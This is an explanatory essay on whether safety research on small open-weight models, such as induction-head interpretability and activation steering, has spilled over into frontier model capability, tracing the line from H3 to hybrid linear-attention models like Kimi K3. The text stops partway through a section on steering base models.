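# Do Safety Methods Built on Small Open Models Make Frontier AI More Capable?

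## Small open models and what counts as spillover

AI safety research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to find out when they do not. Much of the technical work uses small open-weight language models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, inspect and change. The most capable models at a given time, known as frontier models, are usually far larger, and many run only on their developers' servers. A method that researchers first built on small models for safety may also make models more capable in general, or cheaper to train and run. Such gains are called spillover.

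A case from 2022 shows why spillover is hard to judge. Language models use an operation called attention to draw on earlier text. In December of that year, a group based mostly at Stanford University published H3, a substitute for attention that needs less computation. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tested existing substitutes on tiny artificial languages to learn why they did worse than attention. They took the idea for these tests from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which the AI company Anthropic had published nine months earlier. The stated motive of the Anthropic study was safety, on the grounds that people who understood a model's internal structures might fix its present safety problems more systematically and anticipate those of later models. One of the Stanford tests is named after the induction head, a structure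 described by Olsson and colleagues that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again.

So safety research had some part in an attempt to build a faster language model, and some safety researchers began to argue about whether to publish such work at all. But we can't tell from the citation alone whether any leading developer later used H3, or whether its designers would have found equally good tests elsewhere.

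*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the effort to work out the computations inside neural networks. It lists faster models and better-chosen training data among the possible benefits, so researchers in the field don't regard gains of this sort purely as accidents. It cites H3 as an example of a component designed around computations that people understand.

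### How a language model computes and learns

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all the models discussed below are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the standard layer as two additions. Leaving aside a rescaling step, and with h for the vectors that enter the layer:

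h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, the model computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds in a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a pair of matrices with a nonlinear function between them. It works on each position separately, and researchers often find that it retrieves stored facts.

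Both steps add to the existing vectors, so the vectors after any layer equal the starting vectors plus everything the earlier components contributed. This makes it unusually easy to remove one component's contribution to a transformer, or add a new vector, and see how the output changes.

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer for a given token. Activations differ from text to text, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. Much of the safety work on small models involves reading or altering activations.

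A developer first trains a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After each batch, the developer adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable, called the gradient. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues this training on a much smaller collection of prompts and answers worth imitating. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating example answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Models that have gone through a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics or code tend to write a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning in ordinary text, before the final answer. Each token takes computing time, so a method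 that shortens the chain without making the answer worse saves money.

### Why safety researchers work on small open models

The main reason is that most of the methods in question need access to a model's weights, activations or gradients, while a commercial chat system only takes in text and returns text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines whether closed models are adequate for common kinds of language-model research, and rules them out for research on internal mechanisms. An open-weight model is sometimes enough, although questions about where a behaviour came from may also require the training data or the training code.

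Most developers of open-weight models don't release the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" for this reason. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) favours open release as an aid to safety research, but notes that nobody can reproduce a training run from the weights alone.

Repeatability matters almost as much. Companies update their closed models, sometimes without notice, and retire old ones. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in their June 2023 versions, had scores that differed by up to 60% from those of the versions released that March. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can check the result. A closed product may also wrap the model in hidden instructions, filters and search tools, and an outsider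 cannot tell which part produced a given behaviour. Downloaded weights avoid both problems, provided the researcher keeps a copy and records the software and hardware used.

Cost is a stronger reason for choosing small models than for choosing open ones. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that a closed model is often cheaper and easier for someone who only wants text, since running an open model locally takes hardware and skill. Interpretability work, however, involves many runs. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) more than 50,000 times. Fu and colleagues ran their artificial-language tests on two-layer models with 5,000 training examples. Experiments like these would be extremely expensive on a frontier model, even for the company that owns it.

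Six families of open-weight models recur in this research:

- GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) is small enough that researchers could trace a whole circuit in it, the set of attention heads that works out who received the drink in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".
- GPT-J (EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, 2021) learned from a public body of text, which let researchers count how often a fact occurs there and compare the count with how well the model answers questions about it.
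- Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) allowed researchers to watch the same training process unfold at many sizes, with the exact data for every step.
- Llama (Meta, from 2023) gave outsiders much stronger models and, from its second generation, chat versions alongside the base models, so that they could look for trained behaviour such as refusal in the activations.
- Gemma (Google, from 2024) came to include a large public set of sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a few active and often interpretable features, which spared other groups the expense of training their own.
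- Qwen (Alibaba, from 2023) comes in many sizes, including base models of a few billion parameters or fewer, and this brought reinforcement learning on reasoning within reach of university budgets.

Pythia is the only one of the six designed as a scientific instrument. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models, at eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on public data in the same order, and saved each model at 154 points during training. Researchers can test whether a certain kind of text causes a certain behaviour by going back to a saved point, changing the text and training again. When Biderman and colleagues made most of the gendered pronouns in the last stretch of training feminine, the models scored lower on a measure of gender bias.

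The weakness of small models is that findings from them may not apply to large ones. In the Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data, but only after about 45% of training. They found hardly any such pattern in the smaller models, so a researcher who had studied only those would have concluded that it did not exist. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty. They describe their evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models, even though their stated goal was to understand frontier models. The difficulty of applying small-model findings to frontier models affects capability gains as much as safety gains.

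### Five questions for each case

Spillover, to give it a stricter definition, is a gain in general capability or efficiency that comes from work done for safety. A method that only makes a model better at refusing dangerous requests does not count. Efficiency does count, because a developer who can run a model for less can spend the difference on a larger model or on longer reasoning. Five questions help to keep apart an idea that inspired someone, an improvement on a small model and a real change at the frontier:

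1. Who built the method, and for what purpose?
2. On which models did they build and test it?
3. What gain did anyone measure?
4. Is there documented use, or uptake, in a frontier model?
5. Would the advance have come anyway?

A method's purpose can be unclear. Some tools that safety researchers rely on are older than the field. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to work on sparse coding in the 1990s, and they credit researchers interested in grammar with spreading probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from activations. If such a tool later improves a frontier model, safety research deserves credit for the adaptation at most. Motives also mix within one organisation. Anthropic publishes safety research and sells frontier models, and a study like that of Olsson and colleagues could serve both purposes, whatever reason its introduction gives. The practical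 course is to go by the purpose the researchers stated at the time and to note where they had another.

Asking which models a study used helps readers avoid overinterpreting a laboratory result or using the term "open models" carelessly. Olsson and colleagues trained their own transformers at Anthropic, so their study is part of the history of small models but is not the work of outsiders using downloaded weights.

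The hardest thing to establish is whether an advance would have come anyway, since nobody can rerun the history of a field without one paper. The quantity to estimate is the safety work's counterfactual contribution, meaning how much later the advance would have come, or how much worse it would have been, without that work. The evidence is circumstantial, and includes whether another group independently reached the same method at about the same time and whether the people who used it cite other sources that would have been enough.

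Whether a result counts as spillover can depend on the measure used. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safety group is studying why an open model with one billion parameters repeats common falsehoods. The group notices that four of the model's 24 layers barely affect its answers to easy questions, and publishes the finding that skipping them makes the model 15% faster on those questions with no loss of accuracy. This is a measured gain from safety work. Now suppose that no frontier developer ever reports using the method, and that engineers with no interest in safety had published a layer-skipping method with the same saving a year earlier. The safety group's work then has no documented uptake and almost no counterfactual contribution, so a headline saying that safety research had made AI 15% faster would be misleading even though the figure is accurate.

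In the example, we stipulated that no developer reported using the method. In practice, such silence is hard to interpret because frontier developers disclose so little about how they train their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before, though the size of the drop is uncertain because the index had revised its scoring points and added companies. Training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that the developers of some no longer publish training code, dataset sizes or training duration. A United Nations University summary of that report names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among these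 developers.

If a company discloses few of the methods it uses, its silence about a method is only weak evidence that it doesn't use it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company uses a certain method. If the company discloses one in five of the methods it uses, its silence should lower the observer's estimate only to about 26%. If it discloses four in five, the same silence should lower the estimate to about 8%. These figures are made up, but someone looking for spillover in closed models is much closer to the first case.

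Some indirect evidence points the other way. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that developers still generally trained, evaluated and debugged their systems with techniques that do not depend on understanding how those systems work internally. If they were right, interpretability had not yet found much use at the frontier for any purpose, including safety. But this is a general judgement, and there could still have been one or two important exceptions.

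Open-weight frontier models are easier to check, at least in part. A company that publishes weights has to publish the architecture too, or nobody could run the model. Barez and colleagues can therefore state which variant of attention Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each use, and outsiders would be able to spot a borrowed architectural idea in the same way. Publishing weights doesn't require a company to disclose its training methods. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, yet Wan and colleagues gave them an average score of only 30 out of 100. If one of them had adopted a safety researcher's method for choosing training examples, outsiders would probably learn of it only if the company disclosed it.

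## Induction heads and cheaper long-context models

Published architectures show that several of the largest open-weight models of 2026 replace most of their attention layers with layers that need less compute. The research behind those layers includes H3, which drew in part on Anthropic's study of induction heads. It is much less clear whether the layers would have come later without that study.

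### How an induction head works

An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the activation at each position. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. It gives most of its weight to the positions whose keys match best, and adds a weighted mixture of their values to the current position.

Take the text "Anna Novak met Tom. Anna", and suppose that every word is a single token. Two heads in different layers together make "Novak" a likely next token:

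1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at "Novak" now also encodes the fact that "Anna" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "Anna" that matches any position whose preceding token was "Anna". The key at "Novak" matches, so that position gets most of the weight.
3. The induction head copies the value at "Novak" into the current position, and this raises the probability of "Novak" as the next token.

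The previous-token head must copy before the induction head can search, so the circuit never occurs in one-layer models. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases would not help.

Olsson and colleagues' larger claim was that these heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured this improvement by comparing the model's loss (its penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, most of the improvement appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. When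 they altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the abrupt improvement shifted to match. In larger models, some heads also matched tokens that were only similar, such as a word and its translation, but the evidence linking heads to in-context learning in those models was mostly correlational. All of the models were Anthropic's own and unreleased, so the case is better evidence about small models than about open ones.

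### Two tests for a cheaper layer

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. While generating text, the model also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which grows with each new token.

A state-space model avoids both costs by keeping a memory of fixed size. With u for the input at step i, x for the memory and y for the output, it computes

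xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

where A, B, C and D are matrices that the model learns in training. Each new token costs the same however much text came before it. In 2022 such models were clearly worse than transformers at language, and it wasn't obvious why. Fu and colleagues raised the possibility that engineers had simply spent far more effort on tuning transformers and the hardware for them.

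Their two artificial tasks were a way to find out. In the induction head task, a special marker occurs partway through a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to output whatever followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs of letters and numbers and then one of the letters again. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2. Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models on each task, using two existing state-space designs (S4D and Gated State Spaces), their own H3 and ordinary attention. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

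| Layer type | Induction head task | Associative recall task |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Gated State Spaces barely beat chance on the induction head task. The older designs were much better at associative recall, though still well short of attention. Fu and colleagues concluded that state-space models could not store the token that follows a particular event or compare tokens across a sequence. They designed H3 to do both.

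### How H3 recalls one pair

An H3 layer computes three signals, Q, K and V, which correspond to attention's queries, keys and values. It then combines two state-space memories with two multiplications:

output = Q × diagonal memory(shift memory(K) × V)

The shift memory holds the last few inputs and shifts them one place at each step, so information about the previous token is still available when the next one arrives. The diagonal memory can hold a number for the rest of the sequence. In a toy version with one number per signal, the sequence is "a 3 b 7 a" and the layer has to recall the pair (a, 3). K and Q are 1 at the letter "a" and 0 elsewhere, and V equals the number at each number and 0 at each letter.

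| | a | 3 | b | 7 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shift memory: K, one step late | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Shift memory × V | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal memory: running total | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Multiplying by V lets a number into the diagonal memory only if "a" came just before it, so the memory stores the 3 but not the 7. Multiplying by Q outputs the stored number only when the current token is "a". Recalling (b, 7) as well would take another channel that responds to "b", and a layer has a limited number of channels. The shift memory does the same job as the previous-token head in a transformer.

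H3 also did well on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and compared their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model predicts the next token about as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, close to the transformer's 20.6 and better than S4D (24.9) and Gated State Spaces (24.0). A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest scored 19.6, better than the transformer. Larger hybrids, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

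In the same comparison, however, Fu and colleagues also added two attention layers to Gated State Spaces, the design that had nearly failed the induction head task, and its perplexity fell from 24.0 to 19.8. The new design, also with two attention layers, had a perplexity only 0.2 points lower. Two layers of ordinary attention could therefore make up most of the deficit that the tests had revealed.

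### From H3 to the delta rule

Two more architectures followed in 2023, and the papers on both cite the induction-heads work as an inspiration. Hyena built on H3 and used long learned filters. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, was also one of Mamba's two authors. H3 applies the same memory update at every step, while Mamba's update depends on the current token, so a Mamba layer can leave its memory almost unchanged at an unimportant word and largely overwrite it at an important one. On a toy induction task, Mamba generalised to sequences much longer than those it had trained on.

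The tests changed too. In H3's associative recall task, the model returns one value at the end, but real text refers back to many things at many points. In late 2023, the Zoology paper introduced multi-query associative recall, in which the model has to return several values from one sequence. For example, it might read "A 1 C 3 B 0 M 8 G 5 E 4" and then have to answer 0 for B and 5 for G.

Zoology also measured recall in ordinary text, using rare pairs of adjacent tokens that had occurred earlier in the same passage. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) applied this measure to models with about 340 million parameters. Only 1.7% of the tokens in its sample completed such a pair, against 6.4% in Zoology, partly because the two studies used different text. On those tokens, all four fixed-memory designs tested did clearly worse than standard attention,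 while on the rest the difference was close to zero. A model can therefore have a respectable average score and still be poor at looking things up, which a recall test will show.

Multi-query recall is difficult for a fixed-size memory because new entries interfere with old ones. Linear attention, a close relative of state-space models, shows the problem clearly. Each head keeps a matrix S as its memory. When token t arrives with key kₜ and value vₜ, the simplest version adds their product and then reads the memory with the query qₜ:

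Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

This memory never discards anything, so if a text says that Anna lives in Paris and later that she has moved to Rome, a query about where she lives returns a blend of the two cities.

The gated delta rule deals with this by correcting the memory instead of only adding to it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDN*, write the update as

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

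with these terms:

- Sₜ₋₁ is the memory before the current token.
- αₜ, between 0 and 1, is a forget gate. It sets how much of the old memory survives this step.
- αₜSₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ is the value that the faded memory currently returns for the key kₜ.
- The bracket is therefore an error, the gap between the new value and the value already in the memory.
- βₜ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error to correct.

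The model computes αₜ and βₜ from the current token. Suppose the memory returns 3 for some key of length one, and the new value for this key is 5. Under the simple rule, the memory would then return 3 + 5 = 8. With α = 1 and β = 1, the delta rule replaces the 3 with 5. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it moves the 3 halfway to 5, giving 4. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the 3 first shrinks to 2.7, and the correction then moves it halfway to 5, giving 3.85.

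Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, has the forget gate but not the correction, while Gated DeltaNet has both. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives each row of the matrix its own forget gate, so one kind of information can fade quickly while another stays. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* that the correction also disturbs values stored under similar keys.

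Moonshot's researchers used the recall test in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which presented the new layer, Kimi Delta Attention, and a model of 48 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token. The paper's experiments begin with three artificial tasks for two-layer models: multi-query recall, repeating a sequence backwards, and tracking 64 separate stacks of items. Kimi Delta Attention had the highest accuracy on all three as the sequences grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and it learned recall and reversal much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2 failed all three. The paper justifies the recall test by its correlation with language-modelling performance. Designers of new layers still use the test; for example, *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) includes multi-query recall among its four synthetic tests.

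### Hybrid models in 2026

None of the large models discussed below relies on fixed-size memories alone. *Kimi Linear* uses one layer of full attention for every three layers of Kimi Delta Attention, because retrieving facts from a long text remains the main weakness of linear attention. Since only a quarter of the layers need a growing cache, Zhang and colleagues report a reduction in cache size of up to 75%, along with up to six times the output speed on a text of a million tokens.

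The three-to-one ratio was chosen from language-modelling results in small trial models. *Kimi Linear* reports a held-out perplexity of 5.65 at that ratio, 5.66 at one to one, 5.70 at seven to one and 5.82 at fifteen to one. Full attention alone scored 5.77, so replacing three-quarters of the attention layers slightly improved predictions as well as reducing computation.

Lindqvist and Orvieto show that a model without any full attention would still be worse at completing the repeated patterns that induction heads handle. They tested predictions of rare tokens occurring for the second time, at least 512 tokens after the first mention. Kimi Delta Attention did about as well as standard attention when a different token preceded the second mention, but when the same token preceded both, it gave the right answer about 40% less probability on average. Training seems to be part of the reason. When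 they trained a single layer specifically on recall, it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a text of 16,000 tokens, so standard training leaves a lot of memory capacity unused.

Moonshot scaled the design up almost 60-fold in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, announced in July 2026 (Kimi, 2026). The model card lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention, a ratio of nearly three to one. In the company's own tests, K3 performed worse than two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, and better than the others it was compared with. K3 is therefore a documented case of the layer being used in a model at or very near the frontier.

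SGLang, a project that makes software for running language models, puts K3's cache at 27 kilobytes per token, or about 27 gigabytes for a million tokens. The cache would take about 105 gigabytes if all 93 layers stored as much as the 24 full-attention layers do. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot claims that the new layers make K3 up to 6.3 times faster at generating text with a million-token context. Moonshot also claims about 2.5 times better "scaling efficiency" than its previous model, Kimi K2, but that number covers every change to the architecture, training and data, so it doesn't measure the effect of the attention layer alone.

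Alibaba made a similar choice in its Qwen3.5 models, which repeat a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full-attention layer (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*). Nemotron 3 Ultra, which the chip company NVIDIA released in June 2026, has 550 billion parameters and 108 layers, which include both attention and Mamba-2 layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that, in a test with 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, the model had 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5, at similar accuracy.

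We should not credit the Mamba layers with all of that gain. NVIDIA ran its own model on one serving program and the competitors on another, choosing the best available settings for each. Nemotron can also predict several tokens at once. However, it uses 55 billion parameters per token, compared with GLM-5.1's 40 billion, so the gain does not come from doing less work in the rest of the network. Qwen3.5 was about 3.7 times as fast as GLM-5.1 in the same test, but its result is harder to interpret because it uses only 17 billion parameters per token, which would make it faster with any kind of attention.

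### How much credit interpretability deserves

Anthropic's safety research had a documented, indirect influence on Kimi K3. Olsson and colleagues described the induction-head circuit and argued that it explains most in-context learning. Fu and colleagues cited that argument as the reason their two tasks mattered, and designed H3 to pass them. Zoology made the recall task harder, and Moonshot's researchers used the harder version to test the layer that they later put into K3.

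Safety researchers noticed this line of work early and discussed H3 on a forum in 2023. One interpretability researcher argued there that no capability advance credited to interpretability had yet contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and that nearly all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as models grow. After Mamba appeared, the same researcher called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities. The researcher now found the earlier case that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models substantially weaker.

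By 2026, layers from this family had scaled to models with trillions of parameters, which settles part of that disagreement. If the 2023 view meant that they would not scale that far, it was wrong. But the researcher who changed position on Mamba still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, because people had long studied how models perform toy tasks and the Mamba paper had not even used the measurements from the induction-heads study. Another participant could easily imagine state-space models reaching the same point without any interpretability work.

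The history of the components supports these doubts. Hartl and colleagues trace the delta rule to a 1960 paper by Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, matrix memories of this kind to 1972, and the use of such a memory inside a neural network to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1992. Linear attention dates from 2020, and researchers had combined it with the delta rule by 2021, a year before Anthropic published its study. According to Huang and colleagues, the combination was already good at associative recall, but nobody could train it efficiently until 2024, when a new algorithm processed the text in parallel chunks. A better understanding of transformers would not have solved that training problem.

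Even the test came only partly from interpretability. The version Moonshot used is based on associative recall, which Fu and colleagues took from an earlier source. Lindqvist and Orvieto cite John Hopfield's 1982 work for the general idea. Only the induction head task came directly from interpretability. But the induction-heads study did give researchers a reason to expect that a model's score on such a small task would predict its performance on real language. That was useful because they have many toy tasks to choose from.

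A layer also probably doesn't need to pass the test at all. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses Mamba-2, which failed all three of Moonshot's artificial tasks. Mamba-2 failed in two-layer models without any full attention, but Nemotron has attention layers that make up for the weakness, much as two attention layers did for Gated State Spaces in 2022. Developers can also choose between layers by training medium-sized models and comparing them on ordinary benchmarks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with the same three-to-one mix as *Kimi Linear*. The AliceAI model's developers adopted Kimi Delta Attention after it beat Gated DeltaNet by 2 to 6 percentage points on mathematics in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters.

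Interpretability's remaining contribution is diagnostic, because the two tasks showed quickly and with little compute where state-space models were failing. H3 was a direct response, though its designers took the form of the layer from linear attention and state-space models. Without the Anthropic study, someone working on these models would probably have tested associative recall anyway, because long-distance lookup was the obvious weakness of a fixed-size memory. A delay of some months is plausible, but a delay of years is unlikely given how much of the design already existed by 2021.

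### Retrieval heads and savings without a new architecture

Other researchers have searched trained models for parts of the attention computation that can be skipped. This work fits the label "open" much better. In 2024, a group studying several families of open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen, found that fewer than 5% of the attention heads do most of the copying of facts from far back in a long text. When the group switched off these "retrieval heads", the models failed to retrieve the relevant passage and gave made-up answers. Switching off a similar number of other heads had little effect.

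DuoAttention, a method published later that year, uses this division of labour to reduce memory use. It keeps the full cache only for retrieval heads. Every other head stores only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so its memory use stops growing as the text gets longer. Its developers reported up to 2.55 times less memory in models where each head has its own keys and values, and up to 1.67 times less where heads share them, with little loss of accuracy. A hybrid like Kimi K3 also relies on the fact that only part of a model needs access to the whole text, but its developer has to decide which layers get that access before training begins.

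Su and colleagues have since applied this kind of analysis to the hybrids. In 12 downloadable models, they found that a few activation values grow extremely large just before each full-attention layer. In smaller test models, deleting only the four largest values at the input to each full-attention layer cut average accuracy by 22% to 64%. When they instead carried the large values through the linear layers in between, accuracy on retrieval tasks rose by 1% to 13% in relative terms, without retraining.

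These interpretability studies of open-weight models measured gains in capability or efficiency, but they count as spillover from safety research only under a loose definition. The retrieval-head work was about factual accuracy, which is at least close to a safety concern. DuoAttention was an efficiency project from the start, and Su and colleagues set out to understand how hybrid models work.

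## Steering vectors and reasoning

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations while it runs. It can change how a finished model behaves without changing its weights. Safety researchers developed the technique on small open models to control things like tone and truthfulness. Since 2025, several groups have used it to make open models reason better or more briefly. Some of the gains on small models are large, though surprisingly trivial changes account for part of them. In the most detailed public test on a frontier model family, Google's Gemini, steering did no better than ordinary prompting.

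### Activation addition on GPT-2 XL

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* and first tested it on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They ran the model on the word "Love" and recorded the activations entering an early layer, then did the same with "Hate". They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations to get a steering vector. They then gave the model the prompt "I hate you because" and added the vector, scaled up several times, at the same layer. GPT-2 XL continued the prompt with an insult when run without the vector, but with the vector it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

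A single completion is weak evidence, so the researchers also measured the effect over many texts. At the best layer, a vector for weddings made GPT-2 XL mention weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% normally. The vector lowered the model's perplexity on sentences about weddings and hardly changed it on other sentences. Adding the word "weddings" to the start of each text raised perplexity on unrelated sentences by 13%, so the vector had a different effect from adding a word to the prompt.

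The researchers presented activation addition as safety work. Their announcement, *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*, calls it an "alignment method", and one of their tests was on toxic language. The method reduced the average toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, from 0.134 to 0.112, but it also made the text somewhat less fluent. At the start of a later version of the paper, the researchers argue that prompting and fine-tuning don't bring out everything a model can do, and they call the remainder an "elicitation overhang". Getting more capability out of existing models was therefore one of their stated aims.

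Other safety-minded researchers developed similar methods. In 2023, one group introduced inference-time intervention, which uses probes to find the attention heads that respond differently to true and false statements, then steers those heads towards truth. Representation engineering, published later that year, added a wider set of techniques for finding and applying steering directions. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the differences in activations over many pairs of examples, such as factual and made-up answers, to control Llama 2's chat models more precisely.

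The idea of steering predates activation addition. Turner and colleagues mention image generators from 2016 that could make a face smile when someone added a "smile vector". They also cite a 2022 study that used gradient descent to find vectors that control the text a frozen language model produces. Activation addition contributed a way to get a vector by subtraction alone, from as few as two prompts. Many people tried the method because this made it so easy to use.

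### Computing a steering vector

Most later work uses a difference of means. Take a set of texts D₊ that show some property and a set D₋ that do not. With a(p) for the activation at a chosen layer on text p, the steering vector u is

u = (average of a(p) over D₊) − (average of a(p) over D₋)

To steer, a program replaces the activation a with

a′ = a + c·u

where the coefficient c sets the strength and the sign. Activation addition is the simplest case, with one prompt in each set.

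An activation in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two texts expressing uncertainty give the activations (2, 1) and (4, 3), which average (3, 2), and two confident texts give (1, 2) and (1, 4), which average (1, 3). The vector for uncertainty is (3, 2) − (1, 3) = (2, −1). If a new text gives the activation (0.5, 2), steering with c = 0.5 adds half the vector, which moves the activation to (1.5, 1.5) and should make the model sound less sure, while c = −0.5 moves it to (−0.5, 2.5) and should make the model sound more confident.

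The coefficient has to be chosen carefully because large values can harm the model's predictions on unrelated text. With the wedding vector in GPT-2 XL, this began at values above about 3 at a middle layer. A vector also pushes in the same direction whether or not that helps with the current sentence. This is a serious limitation for behaviours that are useful only at certain moments, as many reasoning behaviours are.

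### Steering how a model reasons

A thinking model has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for steering vectors in small open thinking models. DeepSeek had made these by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its much larger model, R1. The researchers had GPT-4o label each sentence of the models' reasoning by its role, such as backtracking (dropping one approach for another), expressing uncertainty or testing an example. The thinking models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per answer, compared with 14.4 for ordinary models of the same families, and a larger share of their sentences backtracked or expressed uncertainty.

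The researchers then computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour, using passages that showed the behaviour as D₊ and the full dataset as D₋. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made three of these models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The same held for uncertainty and for testing examples. This showed that the vectors could control the models' style of reasoning. But more backtracking doesn't necessarily mean more right answers, and the models had already learned to reason at length.

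### Steering a base model with help from a thinking model

Most of the same researchers' next question was whether a base model, which has had no such training, already contains the skills. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer and a thinking model decides when to steer it. The final version, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, works as follows:

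1. **Find the kinds of reasoning step.** The thinking model answers about 12,100 exam questions. The researchers average its activations over each of some 430,000 sentences and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Such networks usually have thousands of features, but this one has between 5 and 50, so each feature comes to represent a broad category of step. Another language model names the categories from examples, with labels such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Numeric Calculation Steps".
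2. **Train one vector per category.** The thinking model writes solutions to 9,794 further questions, and the base model predicts each next token of those solutions. Wherever its best guess differs from what the thinking model wrote, the autoencoder assigns the position to a category. Training then adjusts that category's vector so that adding it makes the thinking model's token more likely.
3. **Steer where the models disagree.** As the base model writes a new answer, the thinking model reads along. If both favour the same next token, the base model carries on alone. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the thinking model's activation, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model's activation.

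A small network sets the strength of each intervention. With h for the base model's activation, c for the category and V_c for its vector, the steered activation is

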